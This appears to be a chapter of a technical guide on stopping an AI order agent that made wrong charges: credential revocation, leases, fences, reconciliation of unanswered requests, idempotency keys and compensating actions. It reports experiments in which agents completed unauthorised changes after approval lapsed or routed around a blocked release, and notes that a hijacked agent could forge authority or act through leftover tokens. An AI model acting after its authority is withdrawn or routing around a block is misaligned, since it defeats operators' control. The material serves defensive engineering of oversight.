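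Even then, the gate controls only requests from the machines the shop has restricted. If a copy of the payment key exists elsewhere, whoever has it can charge customers without going through the gate until the payment company rejects the key.

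## Withdrawing access and refusing late actions

The payment company will accept the agent's key until the shop withdraws it, and the agent probably holds other credentials, such as a login for the courier firm. Many services use tokens, strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show it has permission. A token usually works only for a limited time.

### The order of withdrawal

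The shop should take four steps, in this order:

1. Stop issuing new credentials to the agent.
2. Revoke the credentials it already has.
3. Find and revoke any credentials derived from them.
4. Have the receiving systems refuse requests made under the old authority, including requests sent before the stop.

The first step comes first because many services issue tokens in pairs. A program sends an access token with each request. That token lasts perhaps an hour, and the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new one. If the shop revokes only the access token, the harness can use the refresh token to replace it within a second.

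The closing program's separate keys matter in the second step. If it shared the agent's key, revoking that key would leave the shop unable to refund the 22 confirmed charges or look up the six unanswered ones.

Derived credentials are the hardest to find. Zhu and Wang point out that a token may have been used to create another token or to start a job that no longer needs the original, so revoking the original can leave the new token and the job working. The search is easier if the issuer records which credential each new one came from. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a research system that keeps such a record for every permission, along with an optional expiry time and a limit on the number of uses. If someone restores an agent from a saved copy, later revocations override the permissions in that copy, so restoring the order agent from its noon backup would not bring back the permissions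 the shop withdrew at 17:00.

An issuer's record won't include a key that the agent created through a service's ordinary settings page, so the shop also has to search each service for keys and user accounts created since the agent started work.

### A token that still works after revocation

Suppose a separate login service issues the tokens that the payment company accepts. The agent got a 60-minute token at 16:47, and the shop stops the agent and revokes the token at 17:00. The payment company's server checks the login service's digital signature and the token's expiry time without contacting the login service. Revocation changes neither, so the token works for another 47 minutes, until 17:47. At 20 actions in 90 seconds, a copy of the agent on another machine could make about 627 charges in that time, totaling roughly 50,000 euros.

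The payment company could instead check every token it receives with the login service. That makes each payment slower, and an outage at the login service stops all payments. If the payment company stores each answer for five minutes to reduce the load, a revocation can take five minutes to take effect.

Systems that keep their own copies of the permission rules have a similar delay. Kafka, widely used software for storing and passing on messages, runs on several servers, and each server applies rule changes when they reach it. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a test in which a permission was deleted and, after Kafka reported the deletion as complete, a write was sent to a server that had not yet applied the change. The write went through in all ten trials. The delay was deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often such delays occur. But an operator still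 needs to know when the last server will apply a revocation, which may be well after the first confirmation.

Park and Siddique (2026) want services to limit how long they accept outdated permissions. Their document, *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, is a draft for the Internet's main standards body, not an agreed standard.

### Revocation, expiry and leases

The shop can also grant authority that ends without being revoked. A short-lived credential expires at a fixed time, and the harness has to request a new one. A lease, the expiring permission suggested earlier for lost contact, lapses unless the operator's control server keeps renewing it.

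| Method | What ends the authority | When it ends | Harm if something fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| revocation | the operator tells the issuer | when the receiving system learns of it | if the issuer is down, the operator can't revoke anything |
| short-lived credential | the issuer refuses a new one | at the expiry time | if the issuer is down, agents stop partway through their work |
| lease | the control server stops renewing, deliberately or not | at the end of the current period | if the control server is down, every agent stops |

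The difficulty with a lease is choosing its length. If a permission lasts *L* minutes and the control server renews it every *r* minutes, the agent has between *L* − *r* and *L* minutes left when renewals stop. The agent can therefore keep working through any accidental outage of up to *L* − *r* minutes, but it also keeps its authority for at least that long after a deliberate stop.

With 60-minute permissions renewed every 30 minutes, a 20-minute outage does no harm, but an agent can keep acting for up to an hour after it is stopped. Five-minute permissions renewed every two and a half minutes reduce that to at most five minutes, enough for about 67 actions. However, a 20-minute outage would then halt all the shop's agents for 15 minutes or more, some of them after charging a customer but before booking the courier.

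The shop has already decided that a paid order can wait a few hours, so it can accept that interruption and use the shorter period. An agent that has to switch a fraud check back on might need a longer period. In either case, the closing program's permission shouldn't depend on the same control server.

Park and Siddique recommend both short validity periods for granted authority and explicit revocation where the risk justifies them. Revocation can end the authority early, and the authority still expires if the revocation never arrives.

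### The authority number

These methods may not stop a request that has already passed the credential check. To stop such a request, the receiving system needs a fence, which refuses actions issued under withdrawn authority.

One way to build a fence is to give every request an authority number. Suppose the order agent's requests carry the number 7. At the stop, the shop raises the number to 8, and the payment company stores 8 as the lowest number it accepts. If the proxy releases a delayed charge at 17:20, the payment company refuses it because it carries 7, even though the token is valid until 17:47. The closing program's refunds carry 8, so the payment company accepts them.

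The number has to be part of the signed credential, or a hijacked agent could write 8 on its requests. The payment company also has to keep the number in permanent storage, so that a restart doesn't return it to 7.

A fence can also settle some of the unanswered charges. Li showed that a lookup can establish whether a request has run, but not whether it will run later. Once the fence is in force, a charge carrying 7 that hasn't already run can't run. If the shop waits until any recent charges would show up in a lookup and finds none, it can safely close the order.

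Only the payment company can add a fence to its own system. If it doesn't offer one, the shop can put a fence in its own payment program, much as SoundGate checks actions before they leave. That fence can catch a request still waiting inside the shop, but not one the payment company already has.

### Why the check belongs at the commit point

Even a fence at the payment company can be in the wrong place. The six unanswered charges had reached four different stages when the shop stopped the agent. The table compares checking each request when it arrives with checking it when the company takes the money, assuming both delayed requests eventually arrive.

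| Position at the stop | Charges | Check on arrival | Check when the money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the agent machine's buffer | 1 | refused | refused |
| held by the proxy | 1 | refused | refused |
| received but not processed | 2 | customers pay | refused |
| processed, with the reply lost | 2 | customers have already paid | customers have already paid |

With the check on arrival, four customers pay a total of 320 euros. With the later check, two customers pay a total of 160 euros. The difference comes from the two requests that passed the check on arrival before the number changed.

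Santos-Grueiro produced this failure in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. The test paused a request to create an object after Kubernetes had approved it, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes refused a new request, but it still created the object in all 30 trials when the test released the old one. A second permission check just before storage prevented this in all 30 trials. That check and the storage step were still separate operations, so a revocation could in principle fall between them. To close that gap, the receiving system has to check the authority and make the change in one indivisible step.

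Checking the rules a second time was not enough to fix Kafka. A write that the test paused after its permission check still went through when released, even though every server had applied the revocation by then. Santos-Grueiro had first assumed that revocation was complete at that point. The repair gives each write an authority number at the permission check and tracks the write until Kafka has stored it. A revocation blocks new writes under the old number and waits for the earlier ones to finish before it reports success.

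With this fence, none of ten trials produced a forbidden write after the success report, and all ten legitimate writes finished. When Santos-Grueiro removed either the block on new writes or the wait for old ones, an old write got through in all eight trials. The full fence cut throughput by 15% to 19% in the test setup, and it covers only one kind of write on a fixed set of servers.

Sometimes the receiving system offers the right check but the agent's tool leaves it out. GitHub, for example, lets a program send the identifier of the reviewed version with a request to merge, and refuses the merge if the code has changed since. The GitHub tool for MCP that Santos-Grueiro tested had no field for that identifier, and it merged a version that nobody had approved. The agent tools kept such a safeguard intact in only 11 of 20 operations across various services. Before relying on a receiving system's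 check, the shop should make sure that its own tools can use it.

### When another service holds the approval

An indivisible check is straightforward if one system holds both the permission and the thing to be changed, but often they are in separate systems. For example, a manager might approve refunds in one service while a payment company issues them in another. The manager can then withdraw approval after the payment company checks for it but before it issues the refund.

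Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, compared several safeguards for this situation. In the test, an agent prepared a change to a support ticket, and the approval, held by a separate service, was then withdrawn. Each combination in the table gave a consistent result across all 15 runs.

| Safeguard | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn just after the check |
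|---|---|---|
| none | change made | change made |
| check that the ticket is unchanged | change made | change made |
| ask the approval service again | refused | change made |
| single-use reservation | refused | refused |

The reservation is a signed permission for one exact change, valid for a short time. The approval service issues it only if the approval is still live, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the change. In the last column, the approval service refused to issue one. Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation that the approval service has already issued. If the reservation is valid for *τ* seconds and each clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the change can still happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the withdrawal.

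This reservation is also a lease, only much shorter, and choosing its length is again a problem. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost no legitimate changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, but about 99% finished within one second. With a separate program for each worker on cloud machines, at least 95% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. A shop could start with one second and shorten it after measuring its own delays.

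A program can also wrongly allow an action by combining facts from different approvals. Suppose a manager approves a refund, the customer changes the order, and the manager approves the refund for the changed order but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live and the second matches the current order, so a program that checks for each fact separately would allow the refund even though no live approval covers the current order. Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires a single approval to pass every check when the action takes effect.

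Telling the agent about a withdrawal helps, but it can't replace the check. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the agents' instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. When no notice said that one of these had lapsed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, the counts fell to one and zero. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still made 15 unauthorised changes, mostly because it sent the change before the notice could reach it.

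An agent that is refused one action may also try another. In 12 coding runs with three leading models, the release service blocked the agent from publishing its work to the live system because the approval was no longer in place. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test system instead. The agents did nothing wrong, since the instructions allowed this and the test system had its own approval. In a shutdown, though, the shop has to withdraw the fallback permissions as well.

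### A worker with two authorisations

Withdrawal is harder when several parties share an agent. Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker program that acts under two independent authorisations, A and B. In the shop, A might be the order agent's permission to request refunds and B the accounts department's. If the shop shuts the worker down to withdraw A, it also stops the accounts department's refunds, but if it leaves the worker running, refunds requested under A may continue under B's authorisation.

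Zhu and Wang's protocol starts with a step they call a cut. A central ledger permanently retires A's current number, say 7, and moves on to 8, after which nobody can issue or extend authority under 7. The ledger also records a final list of all the systems involved and all the messages already sent between them under A.

The cut doesn't stop work that already has permission. Each receiving system must install its own fence, which takes time. If the cut happens at 17:00:00 and the payment company installs its fence at 17:00:05, a refund made under A at 17:00:02 is still valid. The company must send the shop a receipt for it. After 17:00:05, the company refuses any refund that still relies on A's old number.

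The worker's remaining jobs under A then have to end, unless B alone is enough to authorise them. In that case the worker can move a job to B in one indivisible step. B must be valid at that moment, and nothing else about the job can change.

The protocol has to track messages between providers separately. Suppose the payment company sends a message to the courier firm and then reports that it has nothing left to send. The courier firm, which hasn't received the message yet, reports that it has nothing to process. Both reports are true, but the message can still start new work. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires a final record showing that the recipient accepted it into tracked work, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

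### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The protocol ends with one of three verdicts about A:

- **Quiescent** means that the evidence is complete and A's old authority can't cause any new effect in the listed systems.
- **Not quiescent** means that the evidence includes something still open, such as a running job or a message without a final record.
- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory, but nobody has found a specific open item.

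Waiting never changes a verdict of "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent". If the courier firm doesn't answer, the verdict is still "indeterminate" the next morning. The distinction is useful because the shop can learn what to close from a "not quiescent" verdict and which provider to phone from an "indeterminate" one.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases and got the outcome they had specified for each. The most informative cases used a worker that had already scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway:

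| What the controller did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 of 1 |
| cancelled the task, made the cut and installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the cut. Zhu and Wang then altered recorded runs to break the protocol's rules and recalculated the checksums so that the files looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all 44 altered runs.

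These results are evidence that the program follows its own rules. They provide little evidence about real services, because the tests ran locally, sent no network requests and recorded harmless entries in place of payments. Zhu and Wang also prove that a "quiescent" verdict is always correct, provided that every route to an effect is on the list and every listed system has a working fence. An API key that the agent created and nobody noticed would violate the first condition.

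The protocol can't reach a conclusion about a system that supplies no evidence, and Zhu and Wang argue that no other method could. Suppose two courier firms answer every enquiry identically, but one has nothing pending and the other has a delayed job that will still send a van. Anyone who sees only the answers must give the same verdict on both, and a verdict of "quiescent" would be wrong about the second firm. A shop that used the protocol today would probably get "indeterminate" for at least one of its providers.

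### Related approaches

The three 2026 studies cover increasingly large parts of the problem. Commit-time authorization decides whether one action may take effect now. Santos-Grueiro examines whether a single provider can still carry out old requests, with the advantage of tests on real software (Kafka and Kubernetes). Zhu and Wang combine such findings from several providers, but have not yet done this with real providers.

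Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) is about decommissioning agents. According to Zhu and Wang, it specifies what evidence an operator should have about an agent's authority, running work and commitments before treating it as closed down, and provides a way to check that evidence. It doesn't carry out the shutdown. An operator could use Zhu and Wang's protocol to cut the agent off and collect the evidence, and Lee's method to check it.

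Park and Siddique ask what a revocation should do to work at different stages, a question that comes before any of these mechanisms. They would require every agent protocol to define this separately for proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks. A courier firm, for example, might refuse a proposed booking and cancel an accepted one, but let a driver who has already set out finish the round. Without such a rule, the shop and the courier firm can both believe the revocation worked while they disagree about whether the van is coming.

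## Finding out what unfinished operations did

After the shop withdraws the agent's authority, it still doesn't know what happened to the six charge requests that got no reply. It has to find out before it refunds those customers, closes their orders or restarts the agent. Engineers call this reconciliation, which means comparing your records with the receiving system's and explaining every difference.

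### Five steps after the stop

1. **Save the evidence.** The shop copies the harness's records, the proxy's log and the list of open connections to storage the agent can't change. It does this before restarting anything, because a restart can erase a queue or repeat a request.
2. **List every request without a final answer.** A confirmation or a clear refusal is final. A timeout or a broken connection is not, and neither is a general server error, because the operation may have taken effect before the error occurred.
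3. **Query the receiving system.** The closing program looks up each charge with its own access key. It also downloads all charges since the agent started work, in case the harness sent some that it never recorded.
4. **Classify each request** as done, not done or unknown.
5. **Act on the classification.** Nobody repeats a request merely because no reply came.

Marking an operation "not done" requires the strongest evidence, because a lookup may find no charge while the request is still in transit or before its result appears in the records.

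*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a rule for when retrying a request is justified. A retry is justified if the original request has ended without effect in every possible history that fits both the sender's observations and the service's documented guarantees. It is also justified if the service guarantees that the repeated request can't have a second effect, which is the purpose of an idempotency key.

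### How an idempotency key works

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how version 1 of the company's programming interface uses a key to recognise a repeated request:

1. The harness generates a key for the charge, for example a long random string.
2. It sends the charge and the key together.
3. Once Stripe has begun to execute the charge, it saves the result under that key.
4. If the reply gets lost, the harness sends the same charge with the same key, and Stripe returns the saved result instead of charging the customer again.

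Stripe returns an error if the harness repeats a request with the same key but a different amount. If the first request is still running, the harness should wait and try again with the same key, according to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*. If the saved result is a server error, every repeat returns that error, and the shop has to look up the charge to learn what happened.

Every attempt at one operation has to use the same key. Stripe's software libraries can generate keys automatically, but a harness that restarts would get a new one. Developers therefore need to save the key before sending the request and reuse it after a restart.

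Repeating a request with the same key prevents a second charge, but if the original request never arrived, the repeat will charge the customer for the first time. If the orders had been correct, the shop could have sent all six requests again and each customer would have paid exactly once. Because the prices were wrong, it should look up the charges instead.

### Expired and missing keys

Stripe keeps version 1 keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which it treats a repeated request as a new one. Suppose the shop stops the agent at 17:00 on Friday and somebody restarts it at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. If the harness repeats the six charges with their original keys, every customer who has already paid may pay again. A queue that holds messages for four days, as Amazon's does by default, can cause the same problem by delivering a charge after its key has expired.

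Lead Bank, a US bank, keeps keys for 48 hours, and version 2 of Stripe's interface keeps them for 30 days. Stripe's version 2 also tries to finish failed or partly failed work when it receives the same request again. This is useful in normal operation, but after a stop it could complete work that the operator wanted to halt.

If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The shop should look up the charge, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and check the webhook messages. If it still can't tell what happened, it should contact Stripe support before retrying.

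Some services don't offer idempotency keys. A few actions are still safe to repeat, such as setting an order's status to "cancelled". For actions that aren't, such as adding a comment, which would then appear twice, the shop has to query the service to find out whether the first request went through. This is much easier if the original request included the shop's own order number, which Stripe recommends storing with each object.

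A query can also return out-of-date results. In Li's simulations, agents that checked before repeating a request whose reply was lost caused duplicates in 0.8% of episodes when the lookup was always current, but in 13.4% when it lagged. The shop should query again after any documented lag has passed.

In Li's tests, when requests had taken effect without a clear reply, leading models caused duplicates in 13% of episodes on services without a lookup, compared with 28% to 31% on services with a misleading one. Without a lookup, the models usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always had the right answer, which a real support desk may not.

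### Completion records

Good records can reduce the number of requests whose outcomes are unknown. In Zhang's research system, the software records each intended action before contacting an outside service, then records the outcome. If a crash occurs after a request is sent but before its outcome is confirmed, the outcome stays marked as unknown. The software can ask the service for a receipt if the service supports that, but it doesn't treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and it never blindly resends the request.

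The shop could apply the same idea with three entries per charge:

| Last entry in the record | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|
| "about to charge", with the key and amount | the request never left the harness |
| "sending" | the outcome is unknown until the payment company confirms it |
| "charged" or "refused" | the outcome is final |

The first conclusion holds only if the harness saves "sending" before it sends the request. If it saves the entry afterwards, a crash in between makes a sent request look unsent.

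A completion record is more reliable if the receiving system writes it in the same indivisible step as the effect, so that neither can exist without the other. The shop can do this in its own stock database by saving the order number together with the reservation. After a crash, it can look up the order number to see whether the reservation was made, as long as no request is still in transit.

### The six charges

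Suppose the shop cut the link between its proxy and the payment company. The payment company has no fence and publishes no limit on how long a request can be delayed. The shop looks up the six order numbers, waits for the lookup's documented lag, and checks again:

| Requests | Payment company's records | Proxy's log | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | charge succeeded | forwarded, no reply | done |
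| 1 | no charge | new connection refused, request deleted | not done |
| 1 | no charge | request received, then the log stops because the proxy restarted | unknown |

The refused connection proves that the fifth request never arrived, and it can't arrive later because the proxy deleted it. The sixth request may have left the proxy just before the cut, or the restart may have erased it. Neither set of records shows which happened.

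Including the 22 confirmed charges, 26 charges are now known to have succeeded, worth 2,080 euros in total. If the sixth request has also gone through or later does, the total is 2,160 euros.

The shop is cancelling all the orders, so only the refund depends on the missing answer. The shop can release the stock for the sixth order immediately. It should mark the payment as "unknown" rather than "failed" and block its software from charging the customer again, issuing a refund or closing the case. A refund by bank transfer could give the customer 80 euros they never paid.

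One employee should be responsible for the case and record the order number, amount, request time and idempotency key. That person asks the payment company to investigate and tells the customer that the shop will refund the charge if it appears. A charge can appear late. For example, after an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations and sends webhook messages about anything this creates. The case therefore stays open, however long that takes, until a charge appears and the shop refunds it, or the payment company confirms that the request did not run and no longer can.

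The shop could also find out what happened by repeating the charge with the same key while the key is still valid, then refunding it. That would normally settle the case the same day. But the repeat might charge the customer for an order the shop knows is cancelled, so for 80 euros it is better to wait.

### Transactions that span several databases

Unknown outcomes can also arise inside the shop. Suppose stock levels are in one database and orders in another, and each reservation must change both or neither. A common method is two-phase commit, in which a program called the coordinator manages the change:

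- **Prepare phase:** The coordinator asks each database whether it can make its part of the change. A database that votes yes saves enough information to either complete or undo the change later, and locks the affected records.
- **Commit phase:** If every database voted yes, the coordinator tells them all to commit, which makes the change permanent. Otherwise it tells them to roll back, which undoes it.

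After voting yes, a database can no longer commit or roll back on its own. If the coordinator disappears at this point, the stock database can't determine whether the order database has committed, and either committing or rolling back could contradict the coordinator's decision. The transaction is "in doubt", and the stock stays locked.

Oracle, which makes database software, lists a broken network connection as one cause, along with server crashes and software errors. Cutting off a machine that also runs the coordinator can therefore block stock unrelated to the agent's fault.

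The shop should normally restore the coordinator and its connections to the databases while keeping the agent disconnected. According to Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions*, the software then completes the transaction automatically, with the same outcome in every database. In a long outage, an administrator can force a commit or rollback to release the locked data. Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions* recommends first checking whether the other databases involved have committed. In Oracle's design, one designated database always commits first, so if it has committed, the others should commit too.

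IBM's *When to force commit and rollback operations and when to cancel resynchronization* calls a forced commit or rollback a "heuristic decision". Suppose a warehouse manager needs the locked stock and has the administrator roll back the reservation, but the order database has already committed. The order now appears to have stock, but the warehouse can sell that stock to someone else. IBM calls this state "heuristic mixed" and leaves the operator to find out what every participant did and make the records agree again. HCL Software's *Independent actions that result in heuristic decisions* describes this manual recovery as complex and slow.

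Using several coordinators reduces the risk. *Paxos Commit*, a protocol described in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators so that the transaction can continue if *F* of them fail. In normal operation with *N* databases, it needs about 2*FN* more messages than two-phase commit, or about four more per transaction with two databases and three coordinators. Paxos Commit wouldn't help with the six charges, because payment companies don't normally let a customer's coordinator lock and commit their records.

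### Experiments on checking and retrying

A shop with hundreds of unanswered requests might want an agent to check them. Recent experiments suggest how well this works depends heavily on the software around the model. In one of them, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), simple retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in 53% of trials.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a checking program that sits between the model and its tools. When an error leaves it unclear whether an action worked, the program checks whether the intended result already exists. The check returns true, false or unknown, and the program repeats the action only if the check returns false.

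The test used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. It had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, where each call had a 35% chance of timing out, the checks reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% for the account task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task.

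These reductions probably overstate the benefit, because the prompt for the comparison agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but their results reach the usual 5% level in only four of six. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried caused duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the version that could retry.

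If the answer is still "unknown" when the checking program runs out of attempts, the program reports failure. After a shutdown, this would make the sixth charge look as if it had never happened.

Besides changes to the agent, Li tested a change to the services that made every action that needed a key accept one. Agents then used keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases, an agent repeated a request that was still in flight with its original key, and none caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1".

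When services didn't accept keys for every action, software that retried automatically reduced the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it repeated requests before the model could check them.

Even a safeguard can lead to more duplicates. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a program described as checking before any identical retry. When requests were still in flight, the model asked a human in 3% of episodes, down from 12% without the program, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The program's check was no better than the model's own at detecting those requests.

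Liu and colleagues tested whether OpenAI models choose the right key after a timeout. They gave the models the valid original key and, in some versions, a second key that was invalid. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, in 39 of 40 when the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", and in 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions with that last label, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

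The second label might mislead a person too, and the test covered only four software tasks with the models' reasoning turned off. But a shop's logs contain keys for many orders, and a model could easily pick the wrong one. It is safer for the harness to select the key by order number and attach it without involving the model.

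## Reversing or compensating for completed actions

After its lookups, the shop has 26 charges to refund. Twelve courier bookings and 40 stock reservations are also still in effect, and four confirmation emails have been sent. The shop can undo some of these actions completely, but it can only compensate for others with new actions.

### Rollback and compensation

A rollback returns data to the values it had before a change. This is safe only while nobody else has used the new values, so databases commonly hide a transaction's changes until it commits. Otherwise, undoing one transaction would also mean undoing every transaction that had read its results, then every transaction that had read theirs. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) warn in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* that these "cascading aborts" can spread uncontrollably.

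Compensation offsets the old action with a new one and keeps the changes others have made since. Suppose the shop had 100 lamps before the agent reserved 40 of them, one per order. Staff then sold five over the counter, leaving 55 available. Restoring the old value of 100 would put back on sale five lamps that customers have already taken home. Adding 40 to the current value gives the correct count of 95.

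Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing its result with a hypothetical history in which the original transaction never happened but all the others did. In the lamp example, that history also ends at 95, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. But suppose the shop's software orders 100 more lamps from the supplier whenever fewer than 60 are available. It placed an order when the count reached 55, which it wouldn't have done at 95. The compensation corrects the stock count but doesn't cancel that order.

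Compensation therefore guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the store would have reached without the agent. In Korth and colleagues' example of a customer returning goods, the store's policy determines whether the customer gets a refund or store credit, and whether the store cancels a supplier order that the sale triggered. Software can sometimes work out a compensation from its logs, but the logs won't contain the returns policy.

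### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *SAGAS* (1987) that long database transactions be split into sequences of smaller ones, called sagas, with other work allowed to run in between, so that long transactions don't hold up short ones. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions make up for the part that completed.

Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. For the order agent, they would be:

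| Step | Action (*T*) | Compensation (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve stock | release it |
| 2 | charge 80 euros | refund the charge |
| 3 | book the courier | cancel the booking |
| 4 | email the customer | send a correction |

With *n* steps, the saga runs in one of two ways:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ if every step succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁ if step *j* + 1 fails

If the courier firm rejects a booking, for example, the shop refunds the charge and then releases the stock. Undoing steps in reverse order protects those that depend on earlier ones. If the shop released the stock before cancelling the courier, its website could sell a lamp that the driver then takes away.

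The second sequence assumes that the failed step had no lasting effect. A database can ensure this for its own transactions, but for the one order where it is still unknown whether the charge went through, the saga software can't determine whether to start with *C*₂ or *C*₁.

A saga also starts compensating only when a step fails. In the shop, every step worked as intended but used a wrong price, and four of the orders had already completed all their steps. Korth and colleagues call such a transaction "committed erroneously", meaning the system had no reason to reject it and someone found the problem later. The shop can still use the same compensations, but a person has to start them.

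### When compensation falls short

The four customers who received a confirmation email may already have relied on it, perhaps by cancelling an order at another shop. Sending a correction would let them know about the mistake but wouldn't restore a cancelled order. The shop might do better to honour the wrong price for these customers, which is a business decision that can't be looked up in a log.

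A compensation can also fail. According to Korth and colleagues, it has to finish once it has begun, because aborting it would make no sense. Within one database, the software can keep trying until it succeeds, but the shop depends on a courier firm that stops accepting cancellations at 17:30. The shop therefore needs a fallback for each compensation, such as turning the driver away at the door. It also has to make retries safe, so every refund needs its own idempotency key.

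Such failures are likely when there are many actions, and the shop needs 82. If each fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that all of them work at the first attempt is 0.99⁸², or about 44%, so the shop should plan for at least one failure.

Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending an email that a customer has read, leaking a password to an outsider, or deleting a record that has no backup.

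### Irreversible steps

An irreversible step is safest at the end of a sequence, because no later step can fail and make it a mistake. Suppose each of the order agent's steps fails 2% of the time. If the agent sent the email first, about 5.9% of the customers who received it would have an order that failed at one of the three later steps (1 − 0.98³), compared with none if it sent the email last.

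Putting the email last doesn't protect customers from a wrong price, because a wrong price doesn't make any step fail. If the mail program holds each confirmation for 15 minutes, the shop can delete any still waiting when it notices the fault. The shop could also require a person's approval whenever a price differs by more than 20% from last week's. If a task has two irreversible steps, they can't both come last, so the approval should come before the first.

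*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. A person first classifies each tool by how well another tool can reverse it. Before the agent acts, a program looks for a sequence of reversing actions and scores each one from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores highest, a compensation with some loss scores lower, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the agent's action if that score is below 0.80.

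With this rule, the order agent could never email a customer, because nothing can reverse the email. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation instead of refusing, but their comparative results cover only the strict version.

They tested it with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, retail and telecoms. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two that had done best without the check got worse. In retail, only one model improved, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they mainly show how much the strict rule interferes with completing tasks. For a shop, it interferes enough that asking for approval is the better option.

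### The account for the 40 orders

Assume that the courier firm charges 6 euros per cancellation and the payment company 0.50 euros per refund. The restricted closing program can do most of the work, in this order:

| Compensation | Number | Direct cost | What it doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel courier bookings | 12 | 72 euros | – |
| refund known charges | 26 | 13 euros | each customer has been without 80 euros for a while |
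| release reservations | 40 | – | sales the shop lost while the stock was unavailable |
| send corrections | 4 | – | anything customers did because of the first email |
| **Total** | **82** | **85 euros** | |

The refunds also return 2,080 euros to customers. The one unknown charge is on hold, and refunding it would add 0.50 euros to the direct cost.

A strict saga would begin with the four corrections because the emails came last. Here the courier cancellations have to come first because of the 17:30 deadline. The corrections can wait for the refunds, so that it is true that the money is on its way back when customers read it. Cancelling each courier booking before releasing that order's stock is the part of the reverse sequence that still matters.

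If the shop misses the deadline and pays the 10 euros per wasted visit assumed earlier, the courier cost rises from 72 to 120 euros. Investigating the six unanswered charges also took staff time, which at 15 euros per charge cost 90 euros, more than the direct cost of all 82 compensations. Good records may therefore save the shop more money than cheaper refunds would.

### Systems that compensate for an agent's actions

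Several research systems build compensation into agent software. They differ in who writes the compensations, who runs them, and whether they could still work after an operator disconnects the agent.

*SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that applies the saga pattern to agents by pairing each operation with a compensating action. A language model plans the task, a person checks the plan, and a model converts it into a program. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. The model also has to work out which tools reverse which others, and what information to give the reversing tools.

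Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave more of this to ordinary software. Their recovery program, RAC, records every tool call in a permanent log. If a call fails, it proceeds as follows:

1. If the error looks temporary, it tries the call again.
2. If that doesn't help, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates for each completed action.

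A developer can list the compensations in advance, or a tool's maker can name them in the tool's MCP description, for example "cancel_flight" as the compensation for "book_flight". RAC queries a model for a compensation only if it finds none in either place.

RAC's design has risks in a shutdown. If the shop blocks the payment company's address, RAC registers a failed call and may retry the charge or look for another way to make it. An operator should turn off both the retries and the search for alternatives before cutting the connection. RAC also treats any tool without a compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless operations such as printing text don't cause errors, but it means the rollback could skip a sent email without warning. In their published pseudocode, the rollback also stops at the first compensation that fails, so one rejected courier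 cancellation could leave 26 customers without a refund.

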